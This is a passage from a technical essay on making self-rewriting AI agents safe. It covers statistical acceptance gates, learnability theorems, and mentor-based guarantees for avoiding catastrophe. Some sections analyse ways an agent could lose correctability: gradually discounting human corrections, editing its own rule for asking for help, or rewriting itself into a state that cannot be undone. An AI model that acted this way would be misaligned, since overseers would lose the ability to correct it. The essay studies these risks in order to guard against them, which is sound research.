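Losses can also add up even if the gate makes no errors. Many tests accept a rewrite that is "not much worse" on old tasks. If each of fifty rewrites may lose half a percentage point, the agent can lose 25 points while passing every test. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) with studying this problem in medical software, where it is called "bio-creep".

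Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, prove the general form of this for agents that revise their harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and code around a fixed language model. The total loss on an old set of tasks is at most the sum of the losses allowed at each later rewrite. They also give a gate that accepts a rewrite only if it strictly improves performance on a mixture of all past tasks. With ten candidates in each of fifty rounds, 1,000 validation tasks per round and a total error budget of 5%, a candidate has to beat the current version by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for a single comparison. Each round needs fresh validation tasks, because the gate loses its guarantee if candidates can adapt to the old ones. Performance on one kind of task can still fall when performance on the mixture improves.

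In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that accepts a rewrite only if its measured gain on tasks the agent tends to fail exceeds the largest loss the gate permits on other tasks, after allowing for measurement error. If the error probabilities of all the steps sum to at most 5%, the total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each accepted step, with 95% probability.

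This gate eventually blocks all progress. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks, the gate permits an average change of 0.05 on the rest, and the measurement errors total 0.03. Once the agent's average reward reaches about 0.92 out of 1, no rewrite can pass, because the largest possible gain is smaller than the worst-case loss the gate uses. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can allow improvement beyond this ceiling if it uses each candidate's measured losses instead of the worst case.

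All these statistical gates certify an average score, and Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. Suppose a candidate gains 0.02 points per task but deletes an archive with no backup once in 10,000 tasks. In a test of 59,000 tasks, it gains about 1,180 points and deletes the archive about six times. If each deletion counts as one failed task, the candidate easily passes. A designer who wants to limit the risk of ruin has to test for it separately, which takes many more trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per task requires about three million trials without a disaster. The designer would have to run them in a simulation or a sandbox, where a disaster does no lasting harm.

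## Whether the rewritten agent can still learn

A rewrite can improve an agent's performance on every test and still make it worse at learning. The agent may then fail to respond to later evidence, including evidence that the rewrite was a mistake.

Suppose an agent tidies an archive and decides whether to delete each file based on its age. Its program uses one threshold, such as "delete files more than 300 days old". On 20 past cases, the best threshold gives 18 right answers. The agent then rewrites itself to use a lookup table that stores the right answer for each of the 20 ages, and its score rises from 90% to 100%. But the table gives no guidance about ages missing from it. The agent also learns less from corrections. If an operator says it should have kept a file that was 320 days old, it just adds one entry to the table, whereas an agent with a threshold can raise the threshold and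 spare many other files.

### How many examples an agent needs

The standard theory of such cases is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The agent sees examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution, then chooses a predictor from its hypothesis class, the set of predictors it can express. The class is PAC-learnable if, for any ε and δ, some number of examples is enough to bring the agent's error within ε of that of the best predictor in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning the same number must work for every distribution.

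Thresholds are easy to learn. Suppose some age threshold gives the right decision for every file, and the agent sets its own threshold at the age of the oldest file it has been told to keep. It then errs only on files between that age and the true threshold. If these make up more than 5% of all files, every example the agent saw fell outside that range. With 59 examples, the chance of all of them doing so is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, however the ages are distributed.

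The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can keep or delete any single file, but it cannot delete the newer of two files and keep the older, so thresholds have dimension 1. Rules of the form "delete files between a and b days old" have dimension 2. Lookup tables of unlimited size have infinite dimension.

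An agent needs more examples to learn from a more flexible class of predictors. Suppose the predictors in a class can label some set of d points in every possible way, each point is equally likely to come up, and coin flips determine the correct labels. After d/2 examples, the agent has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so its expected error is at least 25%, even though some predictor in the class makes no errors. If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

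### The learnability theorem

Wang and colleagues apply this theory to agents that rewrite themselves. Their paper first circulated in October 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In their model, an agent rewrites itself when it can prove from finite evidence that doing so will immediately raise its utility. This rule and the utility function together determine which hypothesis classes the agent can ever reach. Their main theorem is that distribution-free learnability survives rewriting if and only if the VC dimension of every reachable class stays below the same finite number K.

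To prove the "if" direction, they use a standard result called uniform convergence. For a class of dimension at most K and n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every predictor in the class is within

c × √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

of its true error, where c is a constant. The predictor with the lowest measured error is therefore at most twice this distance from the best in the class. Since K does not depend on the rewrites, one sample size is enough however many the agent makes.

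For the "only if" direction, suppose the dimensions have no finite bound. Then for any sample size m, the agent can reach a class of dimension at least 2m. The coin-flip argument gives a distribution on which the expected error after m examples is at least 25%.

The bound on dimension has to cover all the reachable classes together. A class containing a single lookup table has dimension 0, but an agent that picks its class after seeing the data can always pick the table that fits the data. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every class the agent may adopt lies inside one fixed reference family of dimension at most K.

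The same criterion covers most of the five kinds of rewrite. A new architecture affects learning through the predictors it can express, and a new approval rule does so through the classes of predictors it lets the agent reach. A new learning algorithm cannot make a class of infinite dimension learnable, but it preserves the guarantee for a class of finite dimension if it still finds the best fit to the data. Moving to a different general-purpose computer does not change the number of examples needed.

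Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will cross the boundary. They assume that the agent can always find a rewrite that raises its VC dimension by at least 1 and fits the current data perfectly, and that its utility function gives a bonus for capacity. Every such rewrite then raises utility, so the agent keeps accepting them. Few designers would include such a bonus, but the agent in the archive didn't need one, and it could keep enlarging its table as new cases came in.

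### Capacity can also be too small

A PAC guarantee compares the agent only with the best predictor it can still express. An agent that deletes all its predictors but one has a class of dimension 0 and satisfies the theorem, because it always does as well as the best predictor it has left. Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness.

Losing memory can also prevent learning, a case that Wang and colleagues treat separately. They prove that an agent with a fixed, finite number of internal states cannot learn thresholds on the whole numbers, although thresholds have dimension 1. Suppose the agent can end its training in only ten states, so it has at most ten final predictors. Their yes-or-no answers to a given number can form only 1,024 patterns, so among any 1,025 numbers, two must get the same pattern. If only those two numbers occur, equally often, and the true threshold separates them,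 all ten predictors are wrong half the time, however many examples the agent sees.

### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that checks capacity as well as performance:

1. Before looking at the validation data, fix a reference family of dimension at most K, a margin τ, and a bound ε on the measurement error of every predictor in the family.
2. Train the candidate on separate training data.
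3. Reject it unless its whole hypothesis class lies inside the reference family. If the exact dimension is too hard to compute, use an upper bound, such as one based on the number of parameters.
4. Reject it unless its error on the validation data is lower than the current program's by at least 2ε + τ.
5. Otherwise install it, and judge the next candidate in the same way.

Each measured error may be wrong by up to ε, so a measured gain of 2ε + τ implies a true gain of at least τ. For example, with K = 10, 95% confidence, 130,000 validation examples and the constant c set to 1, ε is about 0.01. If τ is also 0.01, a candidate must reduce the measured error by 3 percentage points.

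The 95% guarantee applies to every rewrite at once, because the bound on ε holds for the whole family. The agent can therefore reuse the same validation data for every test without splitting the allowed 5% chance of error among them, provided that nobody used that data to choose the family or the thresholds.

The rule also limits the number of rewrites. If the agent starts with a true error of 30% and the best predictor in the family has 10%, the formula of Wang and colleagues allows at most 20 rewrites, each lowering the error by at least one point. The real limit is seven, because each rewrite must lower the measured error by at least 3 points, and on the same validation data that error can start no higher than 31% and end no lower than 9%. The agent may stop much earlier, because the gate rejects all smaller improvements.

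For their second guarantee, Wang and colleagues prove that the final predictor comes close to the best in the class the agent ends up with. They state that it comes close to the best in the whole reference family, but their proof does not support this, because the agent looks for the best fit only within its current class. If the gate rejects every candidate, the agent keeps its original class, however poor that is.

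### The experiments

Wang and colleagues simulate a classifier that repeatedly raises the degree of its polynomial, up to 30. It has 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, with 35% of the labels flipped at random. They compare the two-gate rule with a "destructive" policy that accepts any increase in capacity that does not raise the training loss.

The rule is demanding with so little data. With K = 31, 95% confidence and c = 0.10, ε is about 0.075, so a candidate has to reduce the validation error by more than 15 percentage points. That is roughly the most it could improve on guessing, since guessing is wrong 50% of the time and the flipped labels keep any predictor's true error at 35% or above. Yet c is still too small for the theorem to apply. For a single predictor with a true error of 40%, the error measured on 60 examples is off by more than 0.075 about 24% of the time, while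 the theorem's limit for the whole family is 5%. With c = 1, ε would be 0.75 and no candidate could pass.

A second design keeps the class fixed and limits how long the agent trains. Wang and colleagues define "step mass" as the sum of the sizes of all training steps. For sufficiently smooth losses, they prove that the expected gap between test loss and training loss is at most a constant times the step mass, divided by the number of training examples. In their follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property*, they report a comparison of this kind on artificial data. They also gave both learners the same small set of corrections and measured how much each improved on related examples outside the set.

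| Measure | Training capped | Training uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Step mass | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The gap nearly doubled while accuracy hardly changed, as the researchers expected. But the differences in the last two rows are smaller than the reported spreads, so they are weak evidence. The researchers call the study a toy, and it does not test the learnability theorem because neither learner could change its hypothesis class.

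### What losing the guarantee means

An agent that loses a distribution-free guarantee may still learn well. The guarantee has to hold for the worst distribution, such as one where coin flips decide which files matter, and real problems usually have more structure than that.

Large neural networks are the obvious example. Wang and colleagues suggest cW log W, for some constant c, as an upper bound on the VC dimension of a common type of network with W parameters. For a million parameters, which is small by current standards, this is about 14 million even if c is 1. Uniform convergence would then need about 5.5 billion examples to bring measured errors within 5 percentage points of the true ones. Networks often generalize from far fewer, and Wang and colleagues accept that a single oversized model may do so. They argue, however, that an agent that keeps expanding its capacity accumulates a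 risk that networks' tendency to generalize well cannot reliably offset. That may be true, but they offer no proof or experiment to support it.

An operator can also measure how good the current predictor is, even if its capacity is high. About 18,400 fresh examples are enough to estimate the error of any one fixed predictor to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many parameters it has. This estimate gives no information about how well the agent will learn its next task.

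A weaker guarantee can hold even when capacity has no limit. Suppose the agent moves through a series of ever larger classes, each of finite dimension, and chooses a larger one only when the better fit outweighs the added uncertainty. It then approaches the best predictor in any of these classes, but the number of examples it needs depends on how complex that predictor is. Wang and colleagues suggest letting K grow as data accumulate. If K is the square root of the number of examples, n, the main error term √(K/n) falls from 0.1 at 10,000 examples to about 0.03 at a million, although K eventually passes any fixed bound.

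An agent with bounded capacity can still stop learning in practice. *Agentic Safety* cites work by Dohare and colleagues (2024) on "loss of plasticity", in which deep networks gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience. This can happen even if a network's size, and therefore its VC dimension, never changes. The theorem does not rule this out, because its "if" direction assumes that the agent finds the best fit in its class, and a network's training procedure may stop finding that fit.

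### When the loss is permanent

Growth in capacity is not permanent in itself. The agent with the lookup table can go back to a threshold and relearn it from the same 20 cases, if it has kept them. It may never choose to, because going back would lower its score on those cases from 100% to 90%. An agent with a bonus for capacity has even less reason to go back. In both cases an outsider could reverse the rewrite, even though the agent's approval rule would reject the change.

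Losing hypotheses is harder to repair. If a rewrite leaves the agent unable to represent a distinction, such as between deleting a file with and without consent, more examples cannot restore that ability unless the agent can also re-expand the set of hypotheses it can represent. An agent that has reduced its own memory may not even be able to store the evidence that it needs more memory.

Rewrites can also gradually reduce the weight an agent gives to human correction, the decline that *Agentic Safety* describes. Suppose each correction at first makes a tenth of the required change, and each rewrite halves this effect. Ten corrections are enough at the start, but after ten rewrites the agent needs 10,240. If the weight reaches zero, corrections have no effect.

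In an environment with traps, even a temporary loss of the ability to learn can do permanent harm, because the agent may take a fatal action before anyone restores that ability.

### Does safety training depend on staying correctable?

*Agentic Safety* argues that human feedback, written principles and similar methods all supply limited data, and that they work only if this data changes the agent's behavior beyond the examples given. The paper calls an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from new human information after any sequence of rewrites it is allowed to make. It also hypothesizes that there is a point of no return after which more feedback may not make the agent correctable again.

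Part of the argument relies on capacity. The paper claims that once the agent's capacity is too large for the available corrections, the agent can satisfy each correction as a special case and leave its general behavior unchanged, as the lookup table does. But capacity alone cannot determine whether corrections generalize. By the same measure, today's large models already have far more capacity than their safety training has examples, yet *Agentic Safety* describes that training as highly effective for models that do not modify themselves. The theorem shows only that corrections might fail to generalize in a model with that much capacity.

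The argument about declining sensitivity is stronger because it does not need the theorem. An agent that expects correction to lower its utility has a reason to give correction less weight, much as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues have a reason to refuse a new utility function. Neither continued training nor good behavior on current tests protects against this. Training updates can keep running with almost no effect, and the tests do not measure how the agent would respond to a later correction.

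*Agentic Safety* proposes testing whether a rewritten agent can still learn by applying a fixed set of corrections and checking whether its behavior also changes on related cases outside the set. A gate could run the test on a copy and reject any rewrite that reduces the agent's response to corrections below a minimum. The paper leaves that minimum to be calibrated for each field of use and accepts that keeping an agent correctable may somewhat reduce its performance. The test covers only the corrections someone thought to include, so an agent that responds well to corrections about deleting files could pass even if it can no longer learn anything about payments.

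## Guarantees that hold when the agent can ask for help

An agent that can still learn from people does not have to discover every danger itself. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent cannot tell the two environments apart before its first action, but it can ask a mentor who knows which one it is in. It watches the mentor press button A and learns that A is safe without trying either button itself.

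An agent that asked for help at every step would do as well as its mentor, but the mentor would have to make every decision. The aim is therefore to keep the agent's regret low while it asks few questions.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent one extra action, which is to delegate. The mentor then picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment just as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees what the mentor chose and what happened next. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

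- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the rewards.
- The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both the environment and the mentor's policy.
- Under each hypothesis, the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

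The mentor can therefore be safe but not very good. If ε is 0.05, a mentor who makes the best move one time in ten and otherwise wastes time harmlessly meets the requirement. In an environment without traps, even a mentor who acts at random may qualify. Always delegating to such a mentor could lead to linear regret, so the agent has to learn to do better than the mentor.

The algorithm is a cautious version of posterior sampling:

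1. Divide time into intervals. At the start of each, draw a hypothesis according to current beliefs and plan to follow its best policy.
2. Before each action, check the remaining hypotheses. If the mentor would sometimes take this action under every one of them, take it.
3. If the mentor would never take it under at least one of them, delegate.
4. Update the beliefs, using the mentor's choice as evidence too, and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

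Ordinary posterior sampling eventually takes a fatal action if a hypothesis with 1% probability recommends it. Kosoy's agent may draw the same hypothesis, but it delegates to the mentor if the mentor would avoid the action under any other hypothesis on the list. An action that passes this check is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the mentor sometimes takes that action and never enters a trap. In "Heaven or Hell", the agent delegates once, sees which button the mentor presses, and rules out the wrong environment.

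The agent also learns something each time it delegates, because it delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the mentor. Kosoy shows that the expected information gain from each delegation is at least proportional to ηε. With N hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most a constant times ln N/(ηε), however long the agent runs. For ten hypotheses, η = 1% and ε = 10%, this limit is about 2,300 times the constant.

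The threshold η keeps the agent from having to delegate because of a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion. But it can also make the agent discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to η(N − 1), or 9% in this example, and the check then no longer protects the agent. For regret to vanish, η has to shrink as the agent becomes more patient.

Kosoy lets η shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and lets the intervals grow at the matching rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, regret is then at most

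C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions and t measures how much a mistake that is not fatal can cost. The bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, which is impossible in "Heaven or Hell" without a mentor. If the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows 10,000-fold, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

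The horizon has to be very long before the bound is informative. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t = 10 and C = 1, the bound falls below 1 only when the horizon exceeds 300 million steps, and below 0.1 at about 3 trillion. The agent also has to choose η and the interval length for a particular γ in advance. A correct description of both the environment and the mentor has to be on a finite list, and this requirement is difficult to satisfy when the environment contains people.

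### When an agent must keep asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does without the list of environments. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

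An agent with sublinear regret can still be almost certain to fail. If the risk of failure is 1/√T at each of T steps, the average risk goes to zero as T grows, but so does the chance of never failing. At T = 10,000, the risk is 1% per step, and that chance is 0.99^10,000, which is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk to go to zero as T grows.

In general, an agent cannot guarantee low regret unless it keeps asking for help. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that if the number of questions is sublinear in T, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

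The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and learning it gives no information about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million random inputs and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it can only guess there. In the construction, each wrong guess adds an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

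With a million sections instead of 10,000, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of survival. The proof therefore needs the number of sections to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T.

### Act when the state is familiar, ask when it is not

The mentor in this construction may follow an arbitrary pattern across thousands of sections. The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if there were no catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues prove this in two cases. In the first, the class has finite VC dimension and the probability of any set of inputs is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under a uniform draw. In the second, the inputs can be arbitrary but the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force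 on the best learner when some policy in the class makes none.

They also assume "local generalization". Suppose the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor would do in a similar state s′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from what the mentor's own action in s would give by at most

L × (distance between s and s′),

for some fixed L. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from earlier ones. It then acts as follows:

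1. A default learner, trained on the mentor's answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states it has asked about and finds the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is within a set distance, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.

Suppose the agent in the archive treats files as similar if their ages differ by at most 10 days. The mentor has deleted a file that was 400 days old and kept one that was 300 days old. If the default learner proposes deleting a file that is 405 days old, the agent deletes it. If the file is 350 days old, the agent asks the mentor, whichever action the learner proposes. At the start, every state is unfamiliar, so the agent asks about the first file it sees.

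The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each. The agent sometimes asks at random to keep the learner up to date. In a later version with one-dimensional states and a million steps, it asks at random in about 3% of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 32 mistakes. The distance threshold is 0.001, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001 × L, and the total extra risk is about 0.03 × L.

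Local generalization rules out sudden jumps in risk between states that the agent considers similar. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, even one of those 32 mistakes would be too many. In an X-ray example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the agent would need a description of the images that placed these two cases far apart. Someone has to get that description right, or at least build a reliable detector of unfamiliar states, and they call such detection a major open problem.

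### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets while asking for help less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues show that it can, under similar assumptions. Their result allows infinitely many states, and the agent initially knows nothing about the environment except the class of policies the mentor might follow.

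Their definition of regret compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent falls into Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, even if it then does as well as possible in Hell.

Local generalization now applies to transitions, so when the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next state change by at most L times the distance between the two states. Any such change might lead into a trap, where the agent can lose up to one unit of reward at every remaining step. By Theorem 8, regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times the total extra risk of catastrophe, where T is the number of steps. With a million steps and a total extra risk of 0.03, the agent loses at most about 30,000 units, or 3% of the maximum.

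The proof splits the regret into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and one from taking worse actions in the states the agent does reach. The familiarity rule does not change, because an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model automatically has sublinear regret in this one.

In the final result, both the regret and the number of questions are at most proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The next table, which ignores constants and logarithms, shows how quickly this guarantee weakens as n grows.

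| Dimensions | Bound on regret and questions | Steps until the bound falls to 10% of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 10²⁰² |

The bound weakens as the number of dimensions grows because the agent has to ask about enough states to cover the whole space, and a space with more dimensions takes far more states to cover. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of earlier demonstrations could improve the bound considerably. They warn that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to compute a finite list of policies that approximates the whole policy class.

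Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor. It learns from the mentor's answers and never uses the rewards, so it cannot find out that the mentor could do better.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can abstain from acting. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs but may behave unpredictably on others. If the inputs all come from one fixed distribution, the agent can achieve sublinear regret, though the bound again depends exponentially on the dimension. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore and sublinear regret is impossible.

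### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption that the environment is an MDP. The agent considers an infinite list of possible environments, each of which may depend on the whole history. The true environment only has to be on the list. The agent takes the most probable environments until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

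Suppose the agent gives three environments probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A risky policy earns 0.9 in the first two and nothing in the third, and a cautious one earns 0.6 in all three. An agent that maximizes expected reward picks the risky policy, which earns 0.81 on average. A pessimistic agent with β = 85% also picks it, because it considers only the first two environments. With β = 95%, it considers all three and picks the cautious policy.

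Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a mentor. At each step, it draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero.

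Their safety theorem covers the first occurrence of any event that a program can recognize from the history and the next action, within fixed limits on time and memory. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes that event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof relies on a twin of the true environment that behaves identently until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true environment's. If β is high enough, the agent includes the twin among the environments it takes the worst case over. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

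The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the agent's initial probability for the true environment. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, guaranteeing a 95% chance of success requires β to be 99.99995%. Events that take a longer program to recognize generally have a smaller c and need more pessimism. Designers can effectively raise w by letting the mentor act for a while first.

The agent can still surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

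These results have serious limits. The agent is computationally intractable unless its list of environments is very simple, and the performance theorem gives no rate of improvement. Plaut and colleagues also group that theorem with asymptotic optimality and other criteria that a ruined agent can satisfy, so all the protection against ruin comes from the safety theorem.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar behavior more simply. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is now just a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 99 and the agent's present policy is worth 0.9. A plan with a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −99 is worth 0, so the agent rejects it. If the value of its best policy drops to −1 or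 below, the agent hands control to a mentor.

The agent can have several mentors, and it also follows one of them at random times to explore. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, its prospects are at least nearly as good as they would be under the best mentor. This guarantee has a rate, but even a ruined agent could satisfy it. In a second theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has caused it. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this second guarantee does not weaken as the environment becomes more complex.

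The agent becomes independent slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's exploration schedule leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion, and 4% around step one trillion.

### Asking for help with a rewrite

These theorems concern ordinary actions, so applying them to self-modification is an inference. One way to apply them is to include the current program and a proposed successor in the state, and let the agent choose between "install" and "keep". Self-modification is then an action like any other, but the theorems' assumptions become much harder to satisfy.

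The mentor has to judge rewrites well. Suppose the mentor installs a ruinous program in 1% of rewrites. Over fifty rewrites, the chance of ruin is about 40%. The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues allows the agent to do just as badly, because it only compares the agent with the mentor. Kosoy's guarantee does not apply, because it requires a mentor who never enters a trap.

A mentor who always answers "keep" is safe if the present program is, but the agent of Plaut and colleagues would learn from it never to rewrite itself. Kosoy's theorem would not apply to this mentor if the best policy included a rewrite, because the theorem requires the mentor to sometimes choose that rewrite. It is enough for a mentor to accept some good rewrites and no ruinous ones, so a mentor, like a gate, can be sound without being complete.

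Avoiding a danger is also easier than recognizing one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we would trust the same mentor never to take those actions. For example, a surgeon can avoid dangerous procedures by keeping to known ones, without being able to tell which of the others are dangerous. A person who writes the agent's new program keeps this protection, but a person who reviews a program written by the agent loses it, because the agent chose what to propose.

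Local generalization is even harder to satisfy. In the archive, changing "delete files more than 300 days old" to "less than 300 days old" alters one word and reverses every decision. If distance measures differences in the text, no useful value of L exists. A distance based on behavior would work better, but no algorithm can always determine whether two programs behave alike. The agent could compare them on a sample of inputs, but it would miss any differences on other inputs.

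Distance between numerical parameters may be more meaningful, as in Scrivens's ball verifier. But if each parameter counts as a dimension, Plaut and colleagues' bound for the robot controller with 240 parameters would not fall to 10% of T until 10⁴⁸² steps.

An agent that seldom rewrites itself can avoid this problem by asking for help every time. Fifty questions in a million steps are a small burden, and the agent would not need to compare programs. It could keep the familiarity rule for ordinary actions. Asking every time would not suit an agent that changes its memory after every task, as many language-model agents do.

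Finally, the rewrite has to leave the rule for asking for help intact. Each proof assumes that the same algorithm runs throughout, so if a successor no longer checks whether a state is familiar, the guarantees no longer apply. Designers could keep the rule in a part of the system that the agent cannot change, like the protected layer of Wu and colleagues.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem might help the agent protect the asking rule itself. A simple program can recognize when an action edits the file that contains the rule, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to make such an edit. But no program can decide in general whether a successor will never ask again, because that depends on everything the successor will do. The protection against edits also ends once the mentor has edited the file, even just to correct a spelling mistake, although the theorem still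 covers narrower events such as deleting the file.

### Agents that reason about their own computations

A mentor provides some knowledge that the agent could work out for itself by thinking longer before acting. Kosoy has sketched "metacognitive agents" that do this. Such an agent has beliefs about the results of computations as well as about the world. It consists of a core, which learns and decides, and an "envelope", which the core can query about computations.

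In Kosoy's simplified model of traps, the agent's prior covers environments that it cannot safely learn by trial and error. The agent can efficiently calculate what the prior predicts after any history, so it can use the prior as a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. It searches the simulated histories for useful regularities, such as a simple rule that identifies safe actions. The agent then uses ordinary learning methods to explore the real environment within the limits of that rule.

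For example, suppose an agent considers a hundred possible factories that differ in many ways, but in all of them an action is dangerous exactly when a warning light is on. The agent could discover this in simulation and decide never to act while the light is on. It could then experiment freely at other times without having to find the exact Bayes-optimal policy, which may be too hard to compute.

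In a more realistic version, the agent would continue this search as it acts, using its updated beliefs. If new evidence made a simple safety rule available, the agent could start using it at once. Kosoy calls such guarantees opportunistic.

Kosoy also uses the framework to describe self-improvement. If a hypothesis about how to learn is true, the agent should be able to discover it and use it in later learning. The agent would then improve by gaining a new belief while its algorithm stayed fixed, so it might not need to rewrite its code. That would avoid some of the dangers of a rewrite, though a false belief about how to learn could also do harm.

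Most of this is a research proposal, though for part of the construction Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a certain kind of belief about a program's output is always well defined. The regret bound defines what a metacognitive agent should achieve and is not a theorem about an existing algorithm. Even for the simplest model of traps, Kosoy says only that an efficient learning method probably exists. In "Heaven or Hell", no amount of simulation could replace a mentor, because the missing information is not in the agent's prior.

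## Delaying, undoing and correcting a rewrite

An agent that cannot tell whether a rewrite is safe, and has no mentor to ask, may be able to put off the decision until it knows more. In 1974, two economics papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, analyzed this choice for projects such as building on wild land that nobody could restore afterward. Both found that people build too readily if they only compare today's estimates of the average costs and benefits. If better information is coming, leaving the land alone has an added value, called option value, because people can still use that information to decide whether to build.

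### What a ten-step test is worth

In the basic example, the present program is worth 100. A permanent rewrite with a probability q of being defective is worth 110 × (1 − q), so rewriting at once is better than leaving the program alone when q is below 9.1%.

Suppose the agent can first run the new program on a copy for ten steps, while the old one keeps working, and that this test reveals any defect. The old program earns 9.56 during the test. The agent then installs the new program if it is good and keeps the old one if it is not. Discounting everything after the test by 0.99¹⁰, or 0.9044, makes testing first worth

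9.56 + 0.9044 × [110 × (1 − q) + 100 × q] = 109.04 − 9.04 × q.

This exceeds 110 × (1 − q) when 100.96 × q > 0.96, or q is above about 0.95%, so the test is worth running unless defects are very rare. The test loses 0.96 if the rewrite is good, because it delays a gain of 0.1 per step by ten steps, and saves 100 if the rewrite is defective.

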